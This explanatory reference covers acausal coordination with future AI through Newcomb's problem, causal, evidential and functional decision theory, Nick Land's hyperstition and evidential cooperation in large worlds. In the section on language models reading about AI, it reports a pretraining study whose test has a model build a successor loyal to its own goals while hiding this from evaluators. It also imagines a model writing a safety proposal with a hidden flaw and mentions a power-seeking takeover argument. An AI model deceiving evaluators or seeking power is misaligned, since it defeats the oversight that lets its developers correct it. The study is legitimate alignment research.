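# Acausal coordination with future AI, and whether it needs backward causation

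## What does it mean to say that a future AI influences the present?

Acausal coordination with future AI is an idea from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between options. The idea is that people living now and an AI that nobody has built yet could each act for the other's benefit, because each can work out what the other will do. No message passes from the AI to the people. "Acausal" describes a dependence between two decisions when neither causes the other. Philosophers have argued about such dependence since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle about two boxes and a reliable predictor. Later writers, many of them on internet forums, applied the same reasoning to AI systems that do not exist yet. Some say that a future AI already "influences" the present, which can sound as if something travels back in time.

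A hypothetical programmer, Mira, is deciding whether to spend her evenings on a project to build a very capable AI. She joins because she expects that the AI, once it is running, will find out who helped and reward them. Has the AI influenced her?

In a forum discussion of almost exactly this case, one participant wrote, *Suddenly I find myself confused. Why is this acausal?* The participant pointed out that someone can buy shares in a company, the company can build an AI, and the AI's work can enrich the shareholders, all by ordinary cause and effect. The reply was that shareholders can count on their money because a legal system enforces their claim, whereas an AI that does not yet exist cannot bind itself to anything. Once it exists, the help has already been given, so rewarding it would use up resources and gain the AI nothing. A simpler answer, offered in a further comment, was to build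 an AI that rewards its builders by design. The builders would then cause the AI's generosity, and the generosity would cause the reward, with each cause coming before its effect.

That answer works only for builders who can settle the AI's behaviour in advance. Mira probably can't, because she is one contributor among many and the finished AI may be able to decide whether rewarding her is worthwhile. The discussion below assumes that the AI will face a real choice.

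### Three readings of "influence"

On the most modest reading, the forecast reading, Mira's belief about the AI influences her. Her belief exists now and has ordinary causes, such as articles she has read and conversations she has had. It would influence her just as much if the AI turned out stingy or was never built. Similarly, someone who packs an umbrella because of a weather forecast is influenced by the forecast, not by tomorrow's rain. Even a phrase as dramatic as the philosopher Nick Land's "invasion from the future" can be read this way.

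On the dependence reading, Mira's act depends on what the AI will actually choose. Suppose she understands the AI's design well enough to follow its reasoning to the end. She can then foresee whether it will pay, and she helps if it will and stays at home if it won't. Her act and the AI's choice match because both reflect the same facts about how this AI thinks. The test of whether this reading fits her is whether she would still have helped if the AI were going to refuse. If she would have, her belief led her to help and the AI's choice made no difference.

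The backward-causation reading is much stronger. It makes the payment itself, twenty years from now, a cause of Mira's joining tonight.

### Why a materialist is expected to reject the last of these

Materialism is the view that everything that happens, including thinking and choosing, is a physical process. Many philosophers now use the word interchangeably with "physicalism", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Physicalism* (2001). The entry illustrates the view with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture made of dots may be symmetrical, but its symmetry is only a pattern in the dots and can't change unless some dots change. For a materialist, Mira's decision depends on the physical facts in the same way, so two worlds that matched in every physical detail would also match in what she decides.

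This alone doesn't restrict the order of events in time, but a companion claim, the completeness of physics, does. It is a premise in a well-known argument for materialism. Bishop, in *The Hidden Premise in the Causal Argument for Physicalism*, states it roughly as the claim that fundamental laws and prior physical events fully determine all physical effects. An older wording by David Papineau, quoted in Gabbani (2013), allows for chance by saying that earlier physical events fix either what happens or how probable it is. The encyclopedia article *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* traces an arm movement back from the muscle fibres to the nerves and then to the motor cortex. We can trace the movement of Mira's fingers as she types her first line of code in the same way, through earlier and earlier events, to the evening when she read about the project. If those events determine what her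 fingers do, or how probable it is, a later payment adds nothing to what determines them.

In backward causation, a cause comes later than its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Backward Causation* (2001, revised October 2025) distinguishes this from time travel and from changing the past. Unlike time travel, backward causation involves neither a causal loop nor a traveller whose watch keeps running forward throughout the trip. It also does not change the past. A later event that influenced yesterday would have helped to make yesterday what it always was, much as an ordinary cause makes tomorrow what it will be without replacing some other tomorrow.

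Materialists can be expected to reject backward causation, but materialism alone does not contradict it. A materialist could hold that some physical events have later physical causes, which is consistent with Lewis's picture of the dots. She would have to drop the word "prior" from Bishop's formula, though, and would need a good reason to do so. Some physicists and philosophers invoke backward causation to explain correlations between entangled quantum particles. Those proposals are contested, and they concern particles and measuring devices, not a later payment affecting a programmer's earlier motives.

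A materialist can easily accept the forecast reading. The dependence reading is harder to accept because it involves more than a forecast, yet no backward causation. The puzzle about the two boxes can help us examine whether such dependence is possible.

### Newcomb's problem

Nozick named the puzzle after William Newcomb, the physicist who thought of it. An agent stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The contents of the opaque box were set by a predictor, meaning an agent that forms a view of what another agent will choose and acts on it before she chooses. The predictor put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. She knows all this, and she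 knows that the predictor has a good record and has already left.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. Taking a box has no effect on what is already in it, so a CDT agent uses the same probability *p* that the opaque box is full when she evaluates each option. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*p* dollars, and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 dollars because she also gets the visible thousand. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* gives the example of a *p* of 1%, where one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. The gap is $1,000 at every value of *p*, so a CDT agent always takes both boxes.

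Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that it would be best news to learn she had chosen. Her own choice is now evidence about the box. Let *q* be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose for simplicity that it is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. If she takes one box, the predictor has foreseen this with probability *q*, and the expected value is

1,000,000*q*.

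If she takes both, the predictor has foreseen that with probability *q* and she gets $1,000; with probability 1 − *q* it was wrong and she gets $1,001,000. The expected value is

1,000*q* + 1,001,000(1 − *q*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q*.

An EDT agent takes one box when 1,000,000*q* is greater than 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q*. This holds when *q* is greater than 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The threshold is this low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one, and it rises when the prizes are closer in size.

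The two theories agree about the facts and disagree about what "if I take one box" should mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and causation with a coin that may be biased. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will too, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. Defenders of CDT say that a sensible agent chooses acts that bring about good results, not acts that are merely signs of them. Carlsmith ultimately rejects CDT but makes a strong case for it by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend would say that taking both boxes will leave you richer.

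Defenders of one-boxing reply that one-boxers get the million and two-boxers mostly don't. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that this answer misdescribes the set-up, because the predictor cares only about what people will do, not how they reason, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

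Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT), which tells an agent to choose as if her choice determined the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. An FDT agent takes one box because a good predictor has already predicted her procedure's output and filled the box accordingly.

Neither EDT nor FDT requires the choice to act backward in time to fill the box. In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares denies that he personally can control the past. He thinks his decision procedure is different, because a predictor can run it, or a simple version of it, before he does, and the output of that earlier run affects everything that comes afterwards, including the contents of the box. This is the dependence reading, applied to the boxes instead of Mira's evenings. A causal decision theorist can accept that the prediction and the choice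 match, but she denies that the match gives anyone a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

People will also leave money behind when there is no match at all. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports a small-stakes version with real payments. One box held $1 for certain, and the other held $3 or nothing. Some participants were told that an AI system had predicted their choice, and others that a random device had filled the box. In the first study, 41% of the AI group took one box, against 26% of the random group. In the second, with 601 participants, 45% and 42% did so in two versions of the AI condition, against 15.3% under the random device. No AI had predicted anything, so the contents of the box depended on nobody's reasoning. The AI condition used only the label and, in one version, a short chat with a language model. The difference in choices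 came entirely from what participants believed, which makes this a clear laboratory case of the forecast reading.

Naito and Shirado think that the AI label pushed people towards evidential reasoning, but the results fit EDT only loosely. With prizes of $1 and $3, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above two thirds, as derived above. Participants in the AI conditions of the second study rated the system's accuracy at about 62% on average. Some individuals may have rated it above two thirds, but one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar ratings, so belief in the predictor's skill does not by itself explain who gave up the dollar.

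### The roles reversed

In the experiment, and in most tellings of Newcomb's problem, the machine predicts and the human chooses. Carlsmith's predictor, for example, is a superintelligent AI called Omega. When the AI has not been built yet, these roles must be reversed. Mira acts first, based on a prediction about the AI, and the AI later makes the choice of whether to pay.

Parfit's hitchhiker, another old puzzle, already has a human as the predictor. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent won't pay either, because she already knows that she is safe, and learning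 that she is $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves both in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, and the driver, seeing this, takes her along.

| | Newcomb's problem | Parfit's hitchhiker | Mira's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who predicts and acts first | Omega | The driver | Mira |
| Who chooses later | The person at the boxes | The hitchhiker | The AI |
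| What a favourable prediction brings the chooser | A full box | A lift to the city | Help in getting built |
| What the chooser then gives up | $1,000 | $1,000 | The reward it pays |

The hitchhiker case is the closer match, because the AI can see that it exists when it chooses, just as the hitchhiker can see that she is in the city. Mira's AI rewards people who help. If it instead threatened people who don't help, the case would become the thought experiment known as Roko's basilisk.

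The rest of this reference depends on the reversal, because it means that the AI has the strange problem, rather than Mira. Mira's decision is ordinary. If her evenings are worth $1,000 to her and the reward would be $10,000, she should help if she thinks that helping gives her more than a 10% chance of collecting. CDT is adequate for that decision, since her help comes before the reward and is one of its causes. The three decision theories matter for the AI's decision. By the time it chooses, Mira has either helped or not, and paying her cannot cause her to have helped. Unless paying brings some later benefit, an AI that follows CDT will keep the money. If Mira can work that out, she will not expect a reward from such an AI.

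The reversal also means that the predictor's accuracy can no longer be assumed. Newcomb's problem stipulates that the predictor is skilled, and with a million at stake even 50.05% accuracy is enough for an EDT agent to take only one box. Mira, however, is a human trying to foresee the choice of a machine that does not exist yet and may be much cleverer than she is. If she would have made the same forecast whatever the AI was going to choose, then the AI gains nothing from being the kind that pays, and only her own belief influenced her.

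## Can a forecast of a future AI change the present through ordinary causes?

A forecast of a future AI can change the present through ordinary causes. Mira reads articles about today's AI systems and forms a picture of the AI that a project might produce. Based on that picture, she expects a reward and joins the project. Her work then makes the AI slightly more likely to exist. Each cause comes before its effect, and the AI appears only at the end, if at all.

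### Telling a forecast from its object

Earlier we asked whether Mira would still have helped an AI that was going to refuse. To make this test more exact, we can hold fixed all the information she has tonight, change what the AI does in twenty years, and ask whether anything tonight would differ.

Mira's decision tonight depends on the articles she has read, not on whether the finished AI pays her. She joins whether the AI pays her or a new owner rewrites its code the day before and it keeps the money, because she has read the same articles in both cases. If the articles had been different, she might well have stayed at home, even if the AI would still have paid her.

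The test works only if the evidence is compatible with more than one outcome. If Mira had the AI's complete program and knew that nobody could alter it, her evidence would already settle whether it pays, so we could not change the payment while keeping her evidence the same. The dependence reading starts from cases like this, but Mira's articles give her far less evidence.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

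A forecast can also bring about the thing it predicts. For example, 1,000 programmers in Mira's position might each be willing to help only if they think the project has a better than even chance of success. Its chance is 20% if none of them help and 80% if they all do. If they all believe the chance is 20%, nobody helps and they are right, but they would also be right if they all believed it was 80%, because everyone would then help. A shared estimate of 60% would be too low, because everyone would help and raise the chance to 80%.

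In mathematics, a forecast that stays correct once people act on it is a fixed point. This example has two, and the programmers could end up at either. Which one they reach depends on what they believe beforehand, so a persuasive article could move them from one to the other. The project's future success does not affect which one they reach.

Nick Land, who taught philosophy at Warwick University and co-founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (Ccru) there in the 1990s, built a grander theory on feedback of this kind. He calls an idea that helps to make itself real a "hyperstition". In an interview with Carstens (2009), *Hyperstition*, he defined the term as a positive feedback circuit that includes culture as a component, and also as the experimental science of self-fulfilling prophecies. On his account, a superstition is merely a false belief, whereas a hyperstition has effects that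 tend to make it true. For example, economic confidence helps to produce the growth that people are confident about. He also gave the example of Jerusalem, which came to have a special destiny because people who believed it had one invested so much in the city.

His third example was cyberspace, which he said began as a fiction and attracted the investment that made it real. The Ccru made a similar claim about William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, whose imagined network resembles the later World Wide Web. This example is harder to establish because, as Moioli (2020) points out in *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, an Italian study of Land's theory of time, there is no proof that the internet's developers took anything from Gibson. Gibson may look like an ancestor of the web only because we know what came later. Showing that a prophecy fulfilled itself requires evidence that people acted on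 it, not just a resemblance between the prophecy and the outcome.

Still, the general idea is sound, and other writers have used it without the rest of Land's system. O'Sullivan's *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science* lists four elements in the Ccru's definition of hyperstition: a piece of culture that makes itself real, a fiction that works as a time-travelling device, an intensifier of coincidences, and a "call to the Old Ones", monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. Alex Williams, a left-wing theorist whom O'Sullivan quotes, kept the feedback loops but left out the Old Ones. He wanted attractive visions of life after capitalism that would help to bring it about.

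### Land's invasion from the future

Land's best-known statement about AI comes from "Machinic Desire", which d'Ancona's *Nick Land the dark magus of AI* dates to 1993. Land wrote there that what we see as the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent ...".

This can be read as a series of ordinary causes. Investors expect more capable machines to make money, so they pay for them. The machines do make money, which pays for still more capable ones, and enough rounds produce a machine intelligence that nobody in the first round intended. Only the expectations and money of people alive at the time drive each round, though the process might look as if its end product had been directing it. On this reading, "invasion" is a slightly misleading metaphor, since invaders normally exist before an invasion begins.

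Land seems to claim more than this. Moioli finds two basic claims in his work, that the future is as real as the past and that it interferes with the present. The first is a respectable view in the philosophy of time, but it does not imply the second. Even if the payment to Mira in 2046 is as real as a past event, it doesn't follow that it affects her in 2026.

For the second claim, according to Moioli, Land relies on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze's distinction between the actual and the virtual, which are both supposed to be real. On this view, the future acts on us as something virtual, in the form of stories that help bring about what they describe. Moioli insists that this is not a later event causing an earlier one along a single line of time, but then it is hard to say how the virtual future does act on us. If it consists of stories that people tell now, the fixed-evidence test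 gives the same answer as it did for Mira, and the influence is ordinary. If it is something beyond the stories, it would have to change what people do while every story, document and memory stayed the same, and a materialist would ask what physical process could do that.

Land also argues from physics. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, tends to increase overall, and many physicists use this increase to explain why time seems to have a direction. Living things and machines reduce entropy locally, so Land asks whether they are small regions of reversed time. But a local fall in entropy does not put any effect before its cause. A refrigerator lowers the entropy of the milk inside it and raises that of the kitchen by more, but its motor still has to run before the milk gets cold.

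It is unclear how literally Land means all this. Moioli says that Land repeatedly rejects naive time travel in his 2014 book *Templexity*. Land was less cautious in October 2025, when Sobchak interviewed him for *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*. Asked whether the spirit-like entities in the Ccru's writings were allegories, he replied that they were not metaphors, and that "time-traveling AIs from the future" was roughly the idea. He added that much of his own writing feels as if it came from the future. A writer who spends decades imagining a particular future could easily have that feeling anyway, so it is not evidence that anything travelled back.

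### Garrabrant's time travel

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a claim that sounds much like Land's. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), he writes that "agency is time travel", and that an agent is a mechanism by which the future affects the past. He reasons that an agent models the consequences of its possible actions and uses them to choose between those actions. In that sense, a later consequence causes an earlier action.

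Suppose a woman boards a bus to get to the hospital. If the bus breaks down on the way, she never arrives, but her idea of arriving still caused her to board. Garrabrant accepts this. In his proposed solution, an abstract model of the consequences comes first, then the choice, then the actual consequences. In AXRP's *9* (2021), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, he also described the agent's model of what will happen as causing the choice.

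Garrabrant brings in time travel because he is trying to repair the mathematics of causation so that it can handle puzzles like Newcomb's problem. He thinks that in Newcomb's problem we want to treat the decision as coming before the filling of the boxes, though physically it comes after. He suggests that the same thing can appear twice, first as a rough version and later in full detail. The predictor's model of the choice would be the rough version, and the choice itself would be the detailed one.

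But the standard diagrams of cause and effect, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, are poorly suited to rough versions. An arrow in such a diagram runs from cause to effect. The full details of the bus journey determine whether the woman arrives, so the natural arrow runs from the detailed version to the rough one. Garrabrant needs the rough version to come first. One could draw it first, but he points out that one could then also add a second copy after the detailed version, and nothing in the diagram would stop the two copies from changing places. He offers the MIRI essay as a preamble to a new mathematical framework, finite factored sets, and does not claim that the essay solves the problem.

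His project needs a richer view of time than most people have, with several kinds of "before" and "after" linked in some regular way, but it does not need physical events to have later physical causes. It may also be misleading to call the woman's idea a version of the future. If the bus breaks down, her idea does not match anything that happens, yet it explains her boarding just as well. There is a match to explain only when a model is reliably accurate, as Newcomb's predictor is.

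A later essay on an internet forum combines Garrabrant's definition with Land's invasion. Its author rules out time travel in the classic sense but holds that accurate predictions let information from possible futures flow into the present. The author also grants that agents make these predictions from past data and present computation, which takes back most of the claim. The rest of the essay is about competition. The author argues that agents that put everything into gaining power will outgrow those that don't, so a machine that pursues only power will control the future unless people find a way to prevent it. This may be wrong, but the predicted outcome would require only ordinary selection.

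One critic of the essay answered with the example of a thermostat. When someone sets it to 20 degrees, it warms the room by responding to the gap between that setting and the present temperature. The final temperature doesn't cause the heating, because the heater runs just the same when an open window on a freezing day keeps the room from ever reaching 20.

### What happens when a language model reads about AI

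Land's loop runs through human culture and is very hard to measure. Language models offer a shorter loop, part of which researchers can measure. A language model learns by predicting text, which includes much about AI, from science fiction to research on how AI systems might deceive their makers. Developers then prompt the model to act as an AI assistant. If most of the AIs in that text are treacherous, the model may act that way too. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", a term they take from Alex Turner. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it tends to pursue aims that its developers don't want.

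The researchers compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Each version was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The baseline version was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the filtered version, they removed documents that mentioned AI or sinister non-human intelligences, about 9% of the total, and repeated other documents to make up the difference. The last two versions were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training data. Language models had written these documents in forms such as news stories, research papers and film plots. The AI characters face high-stakes situations and do the wrong thing in one version's documents and the right thing in the other's.

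The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from the evaluators. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers kept the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, out of the documents to test whether any effect would spread to new situations.

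| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The stories about well-behaved AIs had a large effect that carried over to the held-back scenarios. The evidence that grim stories make models worse is weaker. Adding them raised the rate of misbehaviour by six points in scenarios that matched the documents and did not change it elsewhere. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% does not by itself show much of a tendency to misbehave. The filtered model is better evidence for the worry, because the text removed from its training data was written by people. But the filter also removed neutral discussion of AI, so we can't tell how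 much of the improvement came from removing the grim parts.

Before releasing a model, developers normally put it through post-training, which teaches it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same post-training and tested them again on the scenarios with matching documents. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs now chose the misaligned action less often than the baseline. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in post-training. In other runs, they added the documents about misbehaving AIs only late in training, and some of the harm survived post-training.

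These are small models, much less capable than the ones companies now sell, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. The cost of training limited the researchers to one run per version, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Their post-training left out several methods common at the leading companies. Models trained on the good stories could still become broadly misaligned after further training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

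Even so, this is a real case of text about AI changing how an AI behaves through ordinary causes alone, with no future AI involved. The two sets of documents gave opposite accounts of what AIs do, so they could not both have been accurate forecasts of the same systems. They had whatever effect they had because the models were trained on them, whether or not they were accurate.

### Asking for a document from the future

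A user might type the title of an AI safety paper, date it 2046, and ask a language model to write the rest, hoping to learn what researchers will know by then. The model doesn't have the paper, so it produces whatever text its training makes likely after such a heading.

If the training text suggests that AIs will be writing most research papers by 2046, a model asked to continue a paper dated 2046 will probably imitate an AI author. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour that a model draws on when asked to play a character. The model can draw on many examples of present-day assistants, but for a powerful AI in 2046 it has only forecasts and fiction, much of which is about deception. It might therefore imitate a deceptive author and write a safety proposal with a hidden flaw.

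If the user followed the proposal, its flaw would harm her even though the author is imaginary, and whatever the AIs of 2046 turn out to be like. The fixed-evidence test gives the same result as before. With the training text and prompt held fixed, changing what AIs actually write in 2046 would not change the paper the model produces tonight.

The imitation also can't be more capable than the model that produces it. If asked for a proof that only a much more capable system could find, the model can at best write something that looks like a proof. This would be different if today's model could work out how a particular later AI reasons, perhaps because they shared most of their design, but a date at the top of a page doesn't give the model that knowledge.

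## How can two agents coordinate when neither can affect the other?

The clearest case involves two copies of one computer program. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith imagines a deterministic AI, one that always does the same thing given the same starting state and inputs. It wants money for itself and does not care about copies of itself. Someone copies it exactly and moves the copy too far away for any signal to pass between the two before they choose. Each sees the same room, with the same whiteboard and markers, and can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000.

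This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player gains by defecting (here, keeping the money) whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One program's winnings look like this:

| | The other sends | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| It sends | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| It keeps | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent reasons as it did in front of the two boxes. It keeps the money because doing so earns it $1,000 more whatever the other program does. Its copy does the same, so each ends up with $1,000.

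Carlsmith thinks this is plainly a mistake, because two of the four outcomes in the table can't happen. Unless a computer malfunctions, the programs will do the same thing. Someone could safely offer them ten million dollars to write different words on their whiteboards, because they would fail however hard they tried. The remaining outcomes are $1,000,000 each if both send and $1,000 each if both keep the money, so an EDT agent sends. A CDT agent that is 99% sure its copy will keep the money calculates an expected payoff of only $10,000 from sending, even though it would receive $1,000,000 if it sent.

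The usual defence of two-boxing, that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, is hard to use here because there is no predictor. Supposing that the program is unsure which copy it is doesn't help CDT either, because each copy cares only about its own money, and under CDT keeping is worth $1,000 more in either position. A causal decision theorist can still insist, correctly, that sending doesn't cause the other program's gift. Carlsmith answers that an agent should care about the link between the two choices even though it isn't causal. Whether such a link could amount to control over the past is a separate question, discussed later.

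### How alike must the copies be?

Suppose that the copying introduces small errors, or that one program has a blue hat and the other a red one. Let *a* be the probability that the other program sends if this one sends, and *b* the probability that it sends if this one keeps. For an EDT agent, sending is worth

1,000,000*a*,

and keeping is worth

1,000,000*b* + 1,000.

Sending is better when *a* − *b* is greater than 0.001. It is enough for the other program to send 50.2% of the time when this one sends and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If the other program sends 99% of the time regardless of what this one does, an EDT agent has no reason to send anything.

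Newcomb's problem has the same threshold, which is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit of the other's cooperation. Setting *a* to the predictor's accuracy *q* and *b* to 1 − *q* gives the earlier figure of 0.5005 for *q*. If each program could keep $500,000 instead of $1,000, the threshold would be 0.5, and cooperating would be worthwhile only with a fairly close copy.

A low threshold requires only a small difference between *a* and *b*, but a small difference is hard to detect. If both probabilities are close to a half, someone watching pairs of near-copies would need about two million pairs of each kind to tell a difference of 0.001 from chance. An agent that has never met its counterpart has no such data and must guess. It must also estimate the difference after accounting for everything else it knows. If it already knows that both programs tend to be generous, it may learn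 very little more about the other from its own generous act.

Small differences in what the two programs see can affect whether they make the same choice. Carlsmith considers a program that sees a light indicating that its copy has already chosen. Some agents that would otherwise cooperate see the light and start to think that the matter is settled, so they might as well defect. The copy saw no light, so the program's choice may be poor evidence of the copy's. But two near-copies whose choices soon diverge when they play with toy money might still choose alike when the money is real, which is the case an agent has to decide.

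### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended this reasoning from copies to people. He used a prisoner's dilemma with twenty players. Each player answered C for "cooperate" or D for "defect" and was paid for each pairing with another player. Each would get $57 if everyone answered C and $19 if everyone answered D. In any mixed group, those who answered D would earn more than those who answered C.

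Hofstadter thought that rational players should answer C, and he called this way of thinking superrationality. In a passage quoted in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a later forum post, he argued that if reasoning leads me to C, and I am no different from the others as far as rational thinking is concerned, it will lead them to C too. He rephrased the argument this way to avoid suggesting that one person's answer could change nineteen others. He called the idea "a statement of faith that reasoning is universal", at least among rational thinkers, and denied that it involved any mystical kind of causality.

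The faith is the weak point. Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, addressed a further puzzle to twenty imaginary "leading rational thinkers", but most of the real people he tried his ideas on did not accept them. *Superrationality*, a 2006 mailing-list message, counts this against him and also objects that superrational reasoning considers only one constraint, when rational players must consider all of them.

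Superrational reasoning seems to ignore that D pays more whatever the others answer. This wouldn't matter if the players were bound to answer alike, because the only possible results would then be $57 each and $19 each. So the dispute is about whether they are bound to answer alike, and the disagreement of Hofstadter's own acquaintances with him suggests that they weren't. An EDT agent doesn't have to assume that all rational players answer alike. She needs only enough correlation to pass the threshold, but she has to estimate that correlation for each group she meets.

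### Cooperation between distant civilisations

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applied superrationality to the universe as a whole. Many physicists think the universe is far bigger than the part we can observe, and perhaps infinite. If so, it probably contains many civilisations we can never contact, and some of their members may reason much as we do but want different things. Oesterheld argues that if we give some weight to what they value, they are more likely to give weight to what we value. This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

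Coordination is worthwhile only if the agents have something to gain. Imagine one civilisation that loves music and another that loves wilderness, each caring about what happens everywhere and not just at home. Each has already done so much for its own cause at home, by building concert halls or protecting forest, that doing more there would add little. Both would be happier if each built some concert halls and protected some forest. Neither will ever see what the other did, but neither needs to, just as the copied program doesn't need to watch its copy. The civilisation we help doesn't have to be the one that helps us, as long as our helping is evidence that others in a similar position will help us.

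Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, worked out when such a compromise is worthwhile. He sorts agents into types by their values and circumstances, and assumes that the benefits from different agents add up. When there are many agents, one agent's local actions contribute a negligible part of the total. An agent should therefore consider what happens if all agents of every type join the compromise.

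With two types, suppose that an agent thinks a fraction *r* of the others share her values. Let *G* be what each agent of the other type adds to her values by compromising, and *L* what each agent of her own type takes away from them by compromising. She gains if

(1 − *r*)*G* > *rL*.

If *G* is 3 and *L* is 1, she gains as long as *r* is below three quarters. If she thinks that 90% of the others share her values, the compromise makes things worse by her values, because for every agent that starts helping her cause, nine stop giving it their full effort. Treutlein finds that the gains can also shrink quickly well before that point. In one of his examples, they are roughly proportional to the square of the probability an agent assigns to the other type, so halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the gain. The gains fall more slowly if extra resources lose their value faster.

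The agents also have to settle on the same compromise without discussing it. Treutlein shows that unless they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, some other arrangement would be better for at least one type and worse for none. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a natural compromise for agents to choose when reasoning separately. It maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have had without a deal. But ECL has no negotiations that could break down, so it is unclear what "without a deal" means. Some of the agents might also do better by compromising only among themselves.

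Game theorists normally look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing her own action while the others' actions stay fixed. That standard would rule out this kind of cooperation. Treutlein instead uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria, which allow the players' actions to be correlated. Each action a player might take must be at least as good for her as the alternatives, given what each indicates about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma passes this test. But Treutlein also proves that any outcome better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium passes, so a great many outcomes do. Passing the test shows that cooperation is consistent with some pattern of correlated beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true of agents in distant galaxies.

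Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about what the others value. His cautious advice is to encourage moral reflection and pluralism, and to make sure that our descendants, who should be better at working out how to help, take up this kind of cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the field lists work up to 2025, but the Center does not currently count ECL among its research priorities.

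### Functional decision theory

An EDT agent cooperates because her act is evidence about the other's act, whereas an FDT agent cooperates because both acts depend on the output of a shared procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. They compare it to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, a working calculator on the other side of the world will too, because both are computing the same function. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and buying a green one instead would not have changed the colour of the other.

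FDT borrows an operation from Pearl's diagrams of cause and effect, written "do(*X* = *x*)", which means setting *X* to *x*, updating everything downstream of *X*, and leaving the rest alone. The three theories differ in what they maximise. In the table, *V* is the value of the outcome and E stands for its expected value.

| Theory | Chooses the act *a* with the highest | What the agent supposes |
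|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(*V* given that act = *a*) | She learns that she has done *a* |
| CDT | E(*V* given do(act = *a*)) | Her body does *a*, and only the effects of that change |
| FDT | E(*V* given do(output = *a*)) | Her decision procedure yields *a*, along with everything that depends on its output |

An FDT agent follows four steps:

1. She draws a diagram of her situation that includes, besides physical events, the output of her own decision procedure given what she has observed. Arrows run from this output to whatever depends on it.
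2. For each available act, she sets the output to that act and follows the arrows, changing what they reach and nothing else.
3. She works out the expected value of each resulting scenario.
4. She takes the act with the highest value.

In the diagram for the two programs, one output has arrows to both this program's act and its copy's. If the program sets the output to "send", both programs send and it gets $1,000,000. If it sets the output to "keep", both keep and it gets $1,000. It therefore sends. A CDT agent draws no arrow from its own act to its copy's, so it treats the copy's act as fixed when comparing its options.

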